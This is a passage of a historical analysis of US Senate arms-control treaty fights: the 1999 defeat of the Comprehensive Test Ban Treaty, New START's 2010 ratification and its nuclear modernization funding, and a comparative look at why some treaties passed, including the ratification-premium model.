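By then the treaty's supporters mainly wanted to avoid a vote. At a White House dinner on October 5, senators from both parties had told Clinton he would lose. Lott's side would agree to a delay only if Clinton requested it in writing and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency.

Clinton made the request on October 11 but refused the promise because he wanted to stay free to act in an emergency. Berger said that such a promise would signal to the world that the United States was "out of the non-proliferation business" for an election year. Biden told the Senate that Clinton had already gone further than Carter had in requesting a delay on SALT II. But Carter had needed only the agreement of a majority leader from his own party.

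On October 12, Warner and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, sent the leaders a letter asking them to put off the vote until the next Congress. The letter had 62 signatures, 24 of them from Republicans. Daschle offered his own promise not to try to reschedule the vote "absent unforeseen changes in the international situation". Lott seemed close to accepting it, but Republicans disliked the exception, and Gorton called it absurd.

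Kyl had meanwhile found a legal argument against delay. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. A postponed treaty would therefore go on restraining American testing, and Kyl argued that delay was a way of carrying out the treaty without the Senate's consent. Late that evening he, Coverdell and Helms told Lott they would not support the deal. James Inhofe of Oklahoma said he would block any delay. The vote had been set by unanimous consent, so one objection was enough to prevent a new agreement.

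The supporters had one more chance to block the vote on the treaty on October 13, when Lott needed a simple majority to return to the Executive Calendar and resume debate. Five of the 24 Republicans who had signed the letter could have stopped him by joining the 45 Democrats, but none did. The motion passed 55 to 45 along party lines, and even the four Republicans who supported the treaty voted with Lott. Warner explained that senators should not have to challenge the majority leader in this way.

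That evening the Senate rejected the treaty, which fell at least 18 votes short of two-thirds. The four Republicans who voted for it were John Chafee of Rhode Island, Jeffords, Gordon Smith of Oregon and Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). Every Democrat voted yes except Robert Byrd, who thought the Senate had failed in its duty to examine the treaty and answered "present".

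### Public support and Senate votes

In a June 1999 poll that Kimball's coalition publicized, 82 percent of Americans wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, including 80 percent of Republicans. In Helms's state, North Carolina, the figure was 75 percent. Before the vote, more than 100 newspaper editorials favored the treaty and fewer than ten opposed it.

This support was probably not very strong. In a poll taken soon after the vote, 47 percent said the defeat was a bad thing, 26 percent said it was a good thing, and 27 percent had no view. People who tell a pollster that they favor a test ban may not follow what the Senate does about it. Republican leaders expected the issue to fade soon, and they seem to have been right. Al Gore ran an advertisement about the treaty the day after the vote, but other issues decided the 2000 election.

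Republican senators also had to consider conservative activists, who were fewer than the general public but more attentive. These activists cared a great deal about defeating the treaty, and some had been furious with Lott for supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention. He had told Democrats that he would not put himself through that again. Voting for the test ban risked angering people who supplied much of the party's money and organization, whereas the many constituents who would be disappointed by a no vote were paying little attention.

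### Partisanship, poor preparation or real doubts

The day after the vote, John Isaacs, a veteran arms control lobbyist, blamed partisanship, saying in the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment* that Republicans despised Clinton so much that they would hurt him even at the expense of national security. The party-line vote on October 13 supports his view, since at least 24 Republicans voted to proceed with a vote they had asked their leaders to delay. The Senate had also acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial only eight months earlier. But 26 Republicans had voted against the Chemical Weapons Convention before the scandal that led to his impeachment, so Clinton would have faced considerable opposition anyway.

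Others blamed the White House. Clinton telephoned Lott about two hours before the vote, and Coverdell thought a call a week earlier might have produced a deal. The secretaries of state and defense were at an event in Maine that day. The lack of an early campaign probably did more damage, because Kyl spent the summer collecting promises from Republicans whom the administration wasn't trying to persuade. With better preparation, Democrats would at least have known not to accept Lott's offer.

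Conservatives thought the treaty had failed on its merits. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* pointed out that the no votes included Lugar, Domenici and Olympia Snowe of Maine, none of whom was an isolationist. Lugar's vote is the best evidence for this view, because he had often supported arms control under Clinton and gave specific reasons for voting no. The treaty was also unusually demanding, because it was permanent and allowed no tests. Early in the negotiations the United States had wanted a right to withdraw easily after ten years, but it gave up the idea. A more limited treaty might have been easier to pass, though other governments might not have accepted it.

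Doubts about the treaty were probably enough to keep it from getting 67 votes that October. Partisanship seems to explain why the Senate voted anyway and why nobody negotiated conditions first, and poor preparation seems to explain why Democrats agreed to the vote.

It is harder to say whether the treaty could have passed with more time. The 45 Democrats and the 24 Republicans who signed the letter would have made 69 votes, two more than necessary. But Warner and others who signed it opposed the treaty and only wanted to avoid the harm of a public rejection. Isaacs thought that even six weeks might have been enough to win over the public and key Republicans. Biden, who strongly supported the treaty, told the Senate on October 12 that the chance of changing 22 Republican votes before the 2000 election was "zero". His estimate seems more realistic than Isaacs's, though he had a reason to sound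 pessimistic because he was trying to convince Republicans that Clinton would not bring the treaty back.

### The test ban since 1999

The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, where it remains. President George W. Bush opposed it but did not resume testing. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but never brought the treaty to a vote. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President Trump declined in his first term to ask the Senate to reconsider it, and President Biden supported it but did not push for a vote because Republicans still opposed it.

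The treaty's supporters have turned out to be largely right about the reliability of warheads. Reviews by the National Academies in 2002 and 2012 concluded that the United States could maintain its existing weapons without explosive tests if it kept up the necessary funding. Cohen notes that the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, have vouched for the stockpile every year. By a recent estimate, the country spends about $25 billion a year on stewardship, more than five times the 1999 figure before adjusting for inflation.

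The monitoring network has also improved. By 2021 it was 90 percent complete and had detected all six North Korean tests, and experts believed it could detect underground explosions below one kiloton. But very small or muffled tests are still difficult to detect. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of conducting a muffled test at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. China denies it, and the Arms Control Association says that data from the treaty's network and from civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, which maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect muffled tests better (NNSA 2026).

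On October 30, 2025, Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the government to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider 2026) defends the order by noting that six consecutive State Department reports, four of them under Biden, had described covert Russian and Chinese tests. Trump's energy secretary quickly denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and by late September 2026 there had been none.

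The Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 41* reports that a full underground test would take two to three years to prepare, but a simple one only six to ten months. In the American Foreign Service Association's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, Jill Hruby, a former head of both the NNSA and Sandia, says that very small tests would provide some information but are not needed to maintain the stockpile.

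The senators who defeated the treaty therefore preserved the right to conduct nuclear tests, which no president has used in more than a quarter of a century. But the United States gave up its best chance of obtaining inspections, though consent in 1999 would not have guaranteed them. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect are still outside it, including China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted the same status as the United States. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China in October 2026 to agree to such visits.

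## New START and the nuclear modernization money of 2010

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and let each country inspect the other's forces. President Obama and Russian President Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague on April 8, 2010, and the Senate consented on December 22, 71 to 26. While the Senate was considering it, Obama promised to seek more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and plants that maintain American warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it, but spending on nuclear weapons has kept growing.

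The treaty's cuts were modest. The previous ceiling was 2,200 deployed warheads. On the day of the vote, Kristensen pointed out in *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* that New START did not require either country to destroy any warheads. The United States would keep about 3,500 more warheads in its stockpile. Supporters also wanted to get American inspectors back into Russia, where they had lost access when the earlier START I treaty expired in December 2009.

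### How the offer grew to $85 billion

Jon Kyl, who had organized the defeat of the test ban treaty in 1999, was now the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. He started bargaining over New START before the negotiators had finished it. Brian McKeon, who coordinated the White House's campaign for the treaty, traces the bargain in *Recalling the Senate Review of New START* (2019) to Section 1251, which Kyl wrote into the defense authorization act of October 2009. The section required the president to send Congress, along with the treaty, a ten-year plan and budget for nuclear warheads, the laboratories and plants that support them, and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them.

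In December 2009, 41 senators wrote to Obama that funding for nuclear modernization should begin in earnest in his next budget if he was considering further cuts to the arsenal. That was seven more than the 34 needed to block a treaty, so the White House knew what the Senate wanted about four months before New START was signed.

In February 2010, Obama requested $7 billion for the weapons work of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), nearly 10 percent more than the year before. Linton Brooks, who had run the agency under President George W. Bush, said he would have "killed for that budget". In May, Obama sent the Senate the treaty and the report that Section 1251 required. The report proposed $80 billion for the weapons complex over ten years.

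Kyl denied setting a price for his support, but told reporters in August that satisfying him might take as much as $10 billion on top of what Obama had pledged, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010). He also wanted Congress to appropriate extra money and wanted to see the administration's later budget plans, so that the program would not "peter out". The day before Kyl spoke to reporters, the Foreign Relations Committee had postponed its vote on the treaty because only one Republican, Richard Lugar, had publicly pledged to support it.

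The administration met some of these terms. In late September it persuaded Congress to make an exception for the NNSA in a stopgap spending bill (Reif 2010, *New START and Nuclear Modernization*). The bill held nearly every other program at the previous year's level but gave the weapons complex the increase Obama had requested. The administration also prepared its next budget early so that senators could see it months before the usual date.

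In November, officials flew to Arizona to offer Kyl another $4.1 billion for fiscal years 2012 to 2016. He called it "a step in the right direction" but would not say whether it was enough, according to The Moscow Times' *Key U.S. Lawmaker Noncommittal New START* (2010). He then announced that he did not support a vote that year. Obama answered that he was willing to "go the extra mile" on modernization but that the treaty could not wait, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

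The two men disagreed about timing because the Democrats had just lost six Senate seats in the November elections. When the vote came in December, Obama had 58 Democrats and allied independents and needed nine Republicans if every senator voted. In January he would have needed 14. Delay would have made Kyl's support more valuable, and the administration might have had to offer him more.

The sums in the debate are easy to confuse:

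| Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|
| About $70 billion | The weapons complex over ten years, before Obama's increases |
| $80 billion | The weapons complex over ten years, in the May plan |
| $4.1 billion | The November addition for fiscal 2012 to 2016 |
| More than $85 billion | The weapons complex over ten years, in the November plan |
| About $100 billion | Missiles, submarines and bombers over ten years, a separate budget |

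The $85 billion was the complex's whole budget, so it greatly overstates what Obama conceded. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010), John Kerry, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, put the increase at about $15 billion. Only about $5 billion of that was added after the treaty reached the Senate, half of what Kyl had mentioned in August. Kyl complained that a quarter of the $4.1 billion would go to pensions the government had failed to fund, leaving about $3 billion for weapons work.

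### The budget for missiles, submarines and bombers

The $100 billion for delivery systems came mostly from the Defense Department's budget, while the NNSA belongs to the Energy Department. Reif quotes General Kevin Chilton, who commanded the country's nuclear forces, as saying the money would pay for maintaining and upgrading the existing bombers, Minuteman III missiles and Ohio-class submarines, and for beginning work on a new submarine. It did not cover a new bomber, a new land-based missile or a new cruise missile, because the Pentagon was still studying them.

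The Senate then asked for a commitment beyond this budget. Before the treaty could take effect, the president had to certify that he intended to "modernize or replace" all three parts of the nuclear force: the bombers and their cruise missiles, the land-based missiles, and the submarines and their missiles. Senators had argued for months over a few billion dollars for the weapons complex, but this condition specified no dollar amount. It may have been the more expensive promise, although the old systems would eventually have needed replacing anyway.

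### Why the money needed its own promise

The Senate could attach a condition requiring Obama to request money. "We can compel the President to ask for upfront funding", Kerry told the Senate. But the Senate could not make later Congresses provide the money, because both houses control spending and usually decide it one year at a time. Senators who cared about the money therefore wanted assurances from the president and from the people who wrote the spending bills.

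Four of those people wrote to Obama on December 16. Daniel Inouye and Thad Cochran were the senior Democrat and Republican on the Appropriations Committee, and Dianne Feinstein and Lamar Alexander sat on the subcommittee that handled the weapons budget. In their letter, printed in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010), they supported both the treaty and full funding for modernization. They asked Obama to include the amounts from the November plan in his future budgets. They also asked him to count the NNSA's weapons money as defense spending if he ever limited the rest of the budget, since limits on civilian departments might otherwise reduce it.

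Obama agreed on December 20, two days before the vote. He wrote that his administration would pursue the modernization programs "for as long as I am President" and would consider the NNSA's weapons budget "on the same basis as defense spending". The next day, Alexander announced that he would vote for the treaty and gave the $85 billion plan as one of his reasons.

Neither promise in the letters could guarantee the funding. Obama could speak only for his own budgets, and the four senators could not commit the House or even the rest of the Senate. The resolution of ratification therefore required a report if Congress provided less than the ten-year plan called for. The president would have 60 days to explain how he would make up the shortfall and whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, had described a stronger version that would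 have made failure to fund the plan grounds for withdrawing from the treaty, but the final text does not include that provision.

### The amendments on plants and missile defense

On the last day of debate, Kyl pressed for two new buildings, a plutonium facility at Los Alamos in New Mexico and a uranium plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. They would replace plants dating partly from the 1940s. Kerry put the cost of each at $4 billion to $6 billion. Kyl pointed out that the November plan had added money but delayed their completion from 2020 to 2023 and 2024. He wanted Congress to provide several years of funding in advance, as it does for aircraft carriers, so that builders could work faster. Alexander added that the new uranium plant would save more than $200 million a year in running costs.

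Byron Dorgan, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the plants, thought this made little sense. He said in the Congressional Record (2010) that designers had finished only 45 percent of their work, and that the NNSA could not be confident about costs until they reached about 90 percent, in 2013. Kerry objected that the amendment would create another hurdle before the treaty could take effect.

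They settled the matter by softening the wording. Kyl's original amendment required Obama to certify that he intended to accelerate the design work and request advance funding. The final version required him to certify that he intended to accelerate the work "to the extent possible" and to request full funding once the designs were complete, on a multi-year basis "as appropriate". Obama could honestly certify these intentions and still change his mind later.

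The Senate also accepted an amendment on missile defense from John McCain, Joseph Lieberman and Bob Corker. When Russia signed New START, it had declared that a large enough buildup of American missile defenses could justify its withdrawal. Some Republicans feared that a president would limit missile defenses to keep Russia in the treaty. Obama had already written to Senate leaders on December 18 that the treaty placed no limits on missile defense programs. He promised to do everything he could to deploy all four phases of a planned system in Europe.

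The amendment required Obama to certify that developing missile defenses was American policy, and to tell Russia so when the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification. Kerry accepted it because it described what the administration was already doing. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, was less satisfied, noting that the system's fourth phase was still not under development and could not be ready before 2020, when Obama would be out of office.

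Neither amendment changed the treaty's text, so Obama did not have to reopen negotiations with Moscow. Both gave senators who doubted the treaty a result they could point to. Corker joked that he could call it "the Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010". But Kyl and McCain voted against the treaty the same day the Senate accepted their amendments.

### The vote of December 22

The treaty received 71 of the 97 votes cast, six more than it needed. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) shows that every Democrat and both independents voted yes, along with 13 Republicans. (McKeon counts 12.) The Republicans were Alexander, Corker, Cochran, Lugar, Susan Collins, Olympia Snowe, Lisa Murkowski, George Voinovich, Judd Gregg, Robert Bennett, Johnny Isakson, Mike Johanns and Scott Brown. The seven who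 had been in the Senate in 1999 had all voted against the test ban.

Twenty-six Republicans voted no, and three were absent. Mike Enzi of Wyoming, where a base operated some of the country's 450 missile silos, said he wanted a firm commitment to keep all of them and had not received one. He supported the modernization money, but it did not address the silos, his main local concern. He also objected to Russia's tenfold advantage in tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms that New START did not cover, and said the Senate had rushed its review.

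The condition on tactical weapons was meant for senators who shared that concern. It required Obama, within a year of the treaty's taking effect, to seek talks with Russia on reducing those weapons. The talks could happen only if Russia agreed to them.

### Votes, cover, or money that was coming anyway

Statements by Alexander and Corker are the best evidence that the money won votes. Alexander said that the Senate should under no circumstances ratify the treaty without modernization, and that doing so would leave the country with "a collection of wet matches". Corker said the whole package of commitments made his decision easy. Both represented Tennessee, where the government planned to build the uranium plant, so they also had a local reason to welcome the spending. Cochran had also linked the treaty to the money by signing the appropriators' letter.

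The treaty would have passed without these three senators, since seven supporters would have had to vote no to defeat it. The votes of some of the other ten Republican supporters may also have depended on the money, but Lugar's did not, since he had backed the treaty well before the November offer. Even Alexander gave several other reasons for his vote, including the inspections and the support of military leaders.

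The money seems to have mattered more as political cover. McKeon writes that for much of 2010 Kyl persuaded other Republicans to stay neutral, which forced the administration to deal with him. Several of those Republicans had said they would follow his lead. By December they could point out that Obama had done most of what Kyl had asked, and they no longer had to wait for Kyl to agree. Corker made roughly this argument to undecided colleagues, saying that after so many accommodations the right thing was "to say yes to yes". He also observed that the administration had been solving problems even for senators it knew would vote no. This was probably worthwhile, because others were watching how it treated those senators.

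The money also helped win the support of the weapons laboratory directors. In 1999 the directors hurt the test ban treaty by sounding unsure about maintaining warheads without tests. In 2010 the directors told Kerry and Lugar that they were "very pleased" with the November plan and that the proposed budgets would adequately support the arsenal at New START's limits. Hesitant senators could therefore cite the laboratories in favor of New START.

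New START also had support that had little to do with the budget, including from the Joint Chiefs and seven former commanders of the nuclear forces. Five Republican former secretaries of state endorsed the treaty in the Washington Post on December 2, though they listed the modernization money among their reasons. Krepon gave much of the credit for the result to Republican elders like these, the Senate's leaders, and thirteen "tradition-minded" senators.

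Kyl himself argued that the government would have spent the money anyway. He told the Senate that the weapons complex needed it with or without a treaty, and quoted the NNSA official in charge of the program to the same effect. He also denied that the $4.1 billion was a payment for votes, saying that it reflected better estimates of what the work would cost. The administration gave the same official explanation. And Obama had requested his first large increase two months before he signed the treaty.

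But Obama made that request after Congress had passed Section 1251 and 41 senators had written to him, so he may already have had the treaty in mind. The weapons complex had also struggled to get money from Congress under Bush. Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who had served both presidents, testified in June that he had been trying to get it for four springs and for the first time had "a fair shot". Corker was certain the commitments would not have existed without the treaty.

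Brent Scowcroft, a former Republican national security adviser, and Jake Garn, a former Republican senator, argued plausibly that the treaty gave some Democrats a reason to vote for nuclear weapons spending and some Republicans a reason to vote for arms control. Lugar expected the agreement on modernization to be harder to maintain if the Senate rejected the treaty.

Most of the $85 billion would surely have been spent without the treaty. Even if Congress had frozen the 2010 budget of $6.4 billion, the complex would have received $64 billion over ten years. Some of the $15 billion increase would probably have come too, because the buildings were failing and Gates wanted them replaced. The treaty's clearest effects were to bring some of the money forward and to get a Democratic president and senior members of both parties to promise it in writing.

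### What became of the money

In August 2011 Congress passed the Budget Control Act, which capped federal spending, including defense. The caps weakened Obama's promise to treat the weapons complex like the military, because the military's budget was now constrained too. Congress then gave the NNSA less for fiscal 2012 than Obama had requested, as Kerry had warned it might.

In February 2012 Obama proposed delaying the plutonium facility at Los Alamos for at least five years, and the government later abandoned it in favor of using existing buildings. The uranium plant went ahead at a smaller size and fell years behind schedule. Republicans accused Obama of breaking his word. Michael Turner, an Ohio congressman, introduced a bill to delay the treaty's reductions unless the modernization money was provided.

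The complaint was partly fair. Before New START took effect in February 2011, Obama had to certify that he intended to speed up the design of the plutonium facility and then request full funding for it. A year later, he proposed delaying the facility. But the condition required him only to certify his intention, and members of both parties had voted for the budget caps. The Republican majority in the House had also supported giving the NNSA less than he requested.

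Obama did not keep his missile defense promise either. In March 2013 his defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, canceled the fourth phase of the European system, as Sessions had suspected would happen.

The overall weapons budget recovered. McKeon reported that by 2019 it had grown by more than 60 percent since 2010, and that the weapons complex was on track to receive more over the decade than Obama had promised. That growth would put the annual budget above $10 billion, compared with at most $9.6 billion projected for 2019 in the 2010 plan. Part of the increase came under President Trump, whom Obama's letter did not bind. By then the complex had strong support of its own in Congress and the Pentagon.

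Spending on missiles, submarines and bombers grew far more. The $100 billion plan of 2010 had postponed most of the replacements, and the Pentagon later started a new bomber, a new land-based missile and a new cruise missile as well as the submarine. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that US nuclear forces would cost $1.2 trillion over thirty years, about $400 billion of it for modernization. In 2025 it projected $946 billion over ten years. That figure covers more than the $185 billion in the two budgets of 2010, because it includes operations, communications and likely cost overruns, but the growth is still very large.

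### What became of the treaty

For most of New START's first decade, both countries met its limits and made full use of the inspections. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, and President Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed in early 2021 to extend it for the full five. Biden did not need the Senate's approval for the extension, as the Arms Control Association noted, so the treaty's supporters did not have to find 67 votes again.

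Verification failed while the treaty's limits were still in force. The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would keep to the limits on numbers. So for nearly six of the treaty's fifteen years, the United States went without the inspections that Alexander and others had voted for.

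In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries informally observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. In January 2026 he said, "If it expires, it expires", according to Sasipornkarn (2026), in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*. The treaty ended on February 5, 2026, and Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one.

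The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes this as the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped strategic nuclear weapons. That is slightly too simple, because the United States and the Soviet Union observed the SALT limits only informally after 1977. The weaker substitute in 2026 was a statement by Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, on February 11 that Russia would stay within New START's limits as long as the United States did.

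Few Republicans in Congress seem to have regretted the treaty's end. As early as July 2019, no Republican at a House hearing on arms control with Russia spoke in favor of extending it. Roger Wicker, who voted against New START in 2010 and now chairs the Armed Services Committee, said the treaty came from "a bygone era", according to Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026). Of the 13 Republicans who voted for it, only Collins and Murkowski were still in the Senate. Democrats introduced resolutions urging Trump to negotiate a successor and not to enlarge the deployed force.

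The administration repeated an objection senators had raised in 2010, that New START left out tactical weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said Russia's larger stock of these weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". The Senate had required Obama to seek talks on them, but no agreement followed. DiNanno also wanted to address China's growing arsenal and noted that the United States could draw on its stored warheads if the president decided to. The laboratories and plants that received the modernization money also maintain those warheads.

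China had little reason to accept equal limits. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their statement set out no steps toward limits. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which may leave some room for talks. But in December Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States was still not negotiating a treaty to replace New START with either country.

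## What the treaty fights have in common and where they differ

The Senate also approved four nuclear arms treaties with Moscow that were much less divisive. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. START I and START II cut long-range weapons, and the Moscow Treaty, or SORT, limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. The years in the table are those of the Senate's vote, except for SALT II.

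| Treaty | Signed by | Signature to vote | Joint Chiefs | Main side-payment | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Kennedy (D) | 7 weeks | For, with safeguards | Underground tests, money for laboratories | 80–19 |
| SALT I (ABM Treaty), 1972 | Nixon (R) | 10 weeks | For, with new weapons | Trident submarine, B-1 bomber | 88–2 |
| SALT II, signed 1979 | Carter (D) | No vote | For | MX missile, over 5 percent more defense funding | None |
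| INF, 1988 | Reagan (R) | 6 months | For | None of note | 93–5 |
| START I, 1992 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 14 months | For | None of note | 93–6 |
| START II, 1996 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 37 months | For | Action on Helms's State Department bill | 87–4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 51 months | For | State Department reorganization | 74–26 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | Clinton (D) | 37 months | For | Six safeguards, not negotiated with senators | 48–51 |
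| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | G. W. Bush (R) | 9 months | For | None of note | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (D) | 8 months | For | $85 billion plan for the weapons complex | 71–26 |

Clinton was president when the Senate voted on START II and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Which explanations fit

The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported all ten agreements, so their support cannot explain why the Senate approved eight and not the other two. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) calls the chiefs' backing necessary but not always sufficient. This is probably right, but no president in the table sent the Senate a treaty that the chiefs opposed, so the claim is untested. The chiefs also wanted something in return for their support. An unnamed Pentagon official wrote in 1979 that they had used SALT II as "a tacit lever" for a stronger defense.

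Delay does not predict the result either. START II and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty both waited 37 months for a vote, and the Senate approved START II 87 to 4 but rejected the test ban. In 1974 and 1976, Nixon and Gerald Ford signed two treaties limiting underground tests, which the Senate approved 98 to 0 in 1990. Delay mainly hurts a treaty by leaving time for something to go wrong, as happened with SALT II.

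An approaching election seems to do the most harm to a treaty when the parties already disagree about it, as they did about the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1996. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that holding the New START vote after the midterms gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support it. But the Senate approved START I a month before the 1992 presidential election, with only six votes against.

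The treaties with the best verification did not get the most votes. The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I, which would expire three years before the new limits did. John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". The Senate voted 50 to 45 against his attempt to strengthen the treaty's verification, then approved the treaty unanimously. New START restored inspections, but 26 senators voted against it. Senators seem to demand more verification when they distrust the other government or the president who negotiated with it.

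Outside crises have had mixed effects. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made a test ban more attractive. Nixon signed SALT I while American forces were fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam, and Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008 raised doubts about New START without stopping it.

The most expensive side-payments accompanied some of the narrower votes because presidents offer them when they are short of votes, so this pattern is not evidence that side-payments don't work. George W. Bush offered little for the Moscow Treaty because he did not need to.

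The results track the party of the president who signed the treaty most closely. All six treaties signed by Republican presidents passed, but only two of the four signed by Democrats did. Three of the votes took place in less than four years under Clinton, each time with a Republican Senate. About 91 percent of the Republicans who voted supported START II, 53 percent supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and 7 percent supported the test ban. George H. W. Bush had signed the first two, and Clinton had signed the third. Republican support then rose to 100 percent for the Moscow Treaty and fell to a third for New START, so Republican senators had not simply turned against arms control. Democrats supported nearly all of these treaties, whoever had signed them.

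### Reagan and the 93 votes for the INF Treaty

The Senate approved the INF Treaty on May 27, 1988, by 93 votes to 5, two days before Reagan arrived in Moscow for a summit with Mikhail Gorbachev. By Kreps and colleagues' count, 98 percent of the Democrats who voted supported it, as did 91 percent of the Republicans. Reagan, who had a reputation as a hard-liner, won this approval from a Senate controlled by Democrats.

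Political scientists call this the hawk's advantage, after the saying that only Nixon could go to China. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) sets out the usual explanation, which is that voters know less about a foreign rival than the president does, so they consider who is proposing the deal. A dove generally favors compromise and might propose even an unsafe deal, but a hawk would presumably propose one only if it was clearly worth having, so voters have more reason to trust the hawk's judgment. Hawks may also gain votes by moving toward the political center.

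Republican senators who doubt a treaty also have fewer allies when it comes from a Republican president. In May 1972 Alexander Haig, Henry Kissinger's deputy, expected trouble over SALT I from the party's right wing but added that they "have nowhere else to go". Democrats were not going to help them defeat an arms treaty. Under a Democratic president, Republican doubters can oppose the treaty and the rival party's president at the same time.

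The INF Treaty is an imperfect example of the hawk's advantage because its terms were so favorable to the United States. The Soviet Union had to destroy about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and American inspectors could visit Soviet missile sites. The Senate had also been following arms talks through its Arms Control Observer Group, formed in 1985. Richard Lugar, an original member, called the group "tremendously important to forming a consensus", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*. A dovish president with the same terms and preparation might also have won easily, though perhaps not with 93 votes.

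Gorbachev was a dove, which the usual account does not explain. Goldfien argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. A dove who does not answer to voters has less need to persuade them and is freer to pursue cooperation, and foreign governments prefer to deal with a dove. The best pairing would then be an elected hawk and an unelected dove, such as Reagan and Gorbachev, or Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat. But both of Goldfien's cases had this pairing and both ended in agreement, so they cannot show that other pairings do worse.

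### What a dove has to pay

Kreps and colleagues accept that hawks have an advantage, but argue that doves can overcome it by offering more in exchange for ratification. They call the extra concessions a ratification premium. Their study combines a mathematical model with a comparison of two pairs of treaties, and does not include an experiment.

In the model, each American politician judges military spending by this formula:

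U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources that the United States spends on its military, and f is the share its rival spends. The first part of the formula is what is left for use at home. The second is the American share of whatever the two countries are competing for, multiplied by g, the importance the politician places on that competition. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

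Suppose both countries spend 25 percent and a treaty would cut both to 20 percent. If g is 1.44 for a hawk and 0.64 for a dove (invented values), the formula gives these scores:

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.47 | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

A hawkish president gains from an arms control treaty only if the rival complies, while a dovish president gains even if the rival cheats, because in the dove's view the savings at home outweigh the lost military strength. A senator who does not know whether the rival will cheat can therefore trust a hawk's treaty more than a dove's.

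A dovish president needs an endorser, a hawkish senator who knows whether the treaty is safe and can reassure the others, and that senator can demand a side-payment. The endorsement is still informative because the endorser would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty, and other senators can see what the president gave. Kreps and colleagues expect the side-payment to be military spending that the treaty does not limit, since an unrelated favor would make the endorser's judgment on security look less credible. Clinton's reorganization of the State Department was such a favor, but in return Helms only allowed a floor vote and did not give his endorsement.

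The two pairs of treaties mostly fit the model. Nixon's staff had heard by January 1972 that no more than 20 senators would oppose SALT I. Kissinger later wrote that the weapons promised to the military were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". In November 1978, by contrast, Madeleine Albright of the National Security Council staff calculated that Carter had to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. Carter later said he "didn't particularly object" when Sam Nunn used SALT II to extract promises of defense spending.

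In the second pair, Bush won approval of the Moscow Treaty with few concessions, while Obama's officials had at least thirty exchanges with Jon Kyl over New START. Michael McFaul, who worked for Obama at the National Security Council, said legislators "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could".

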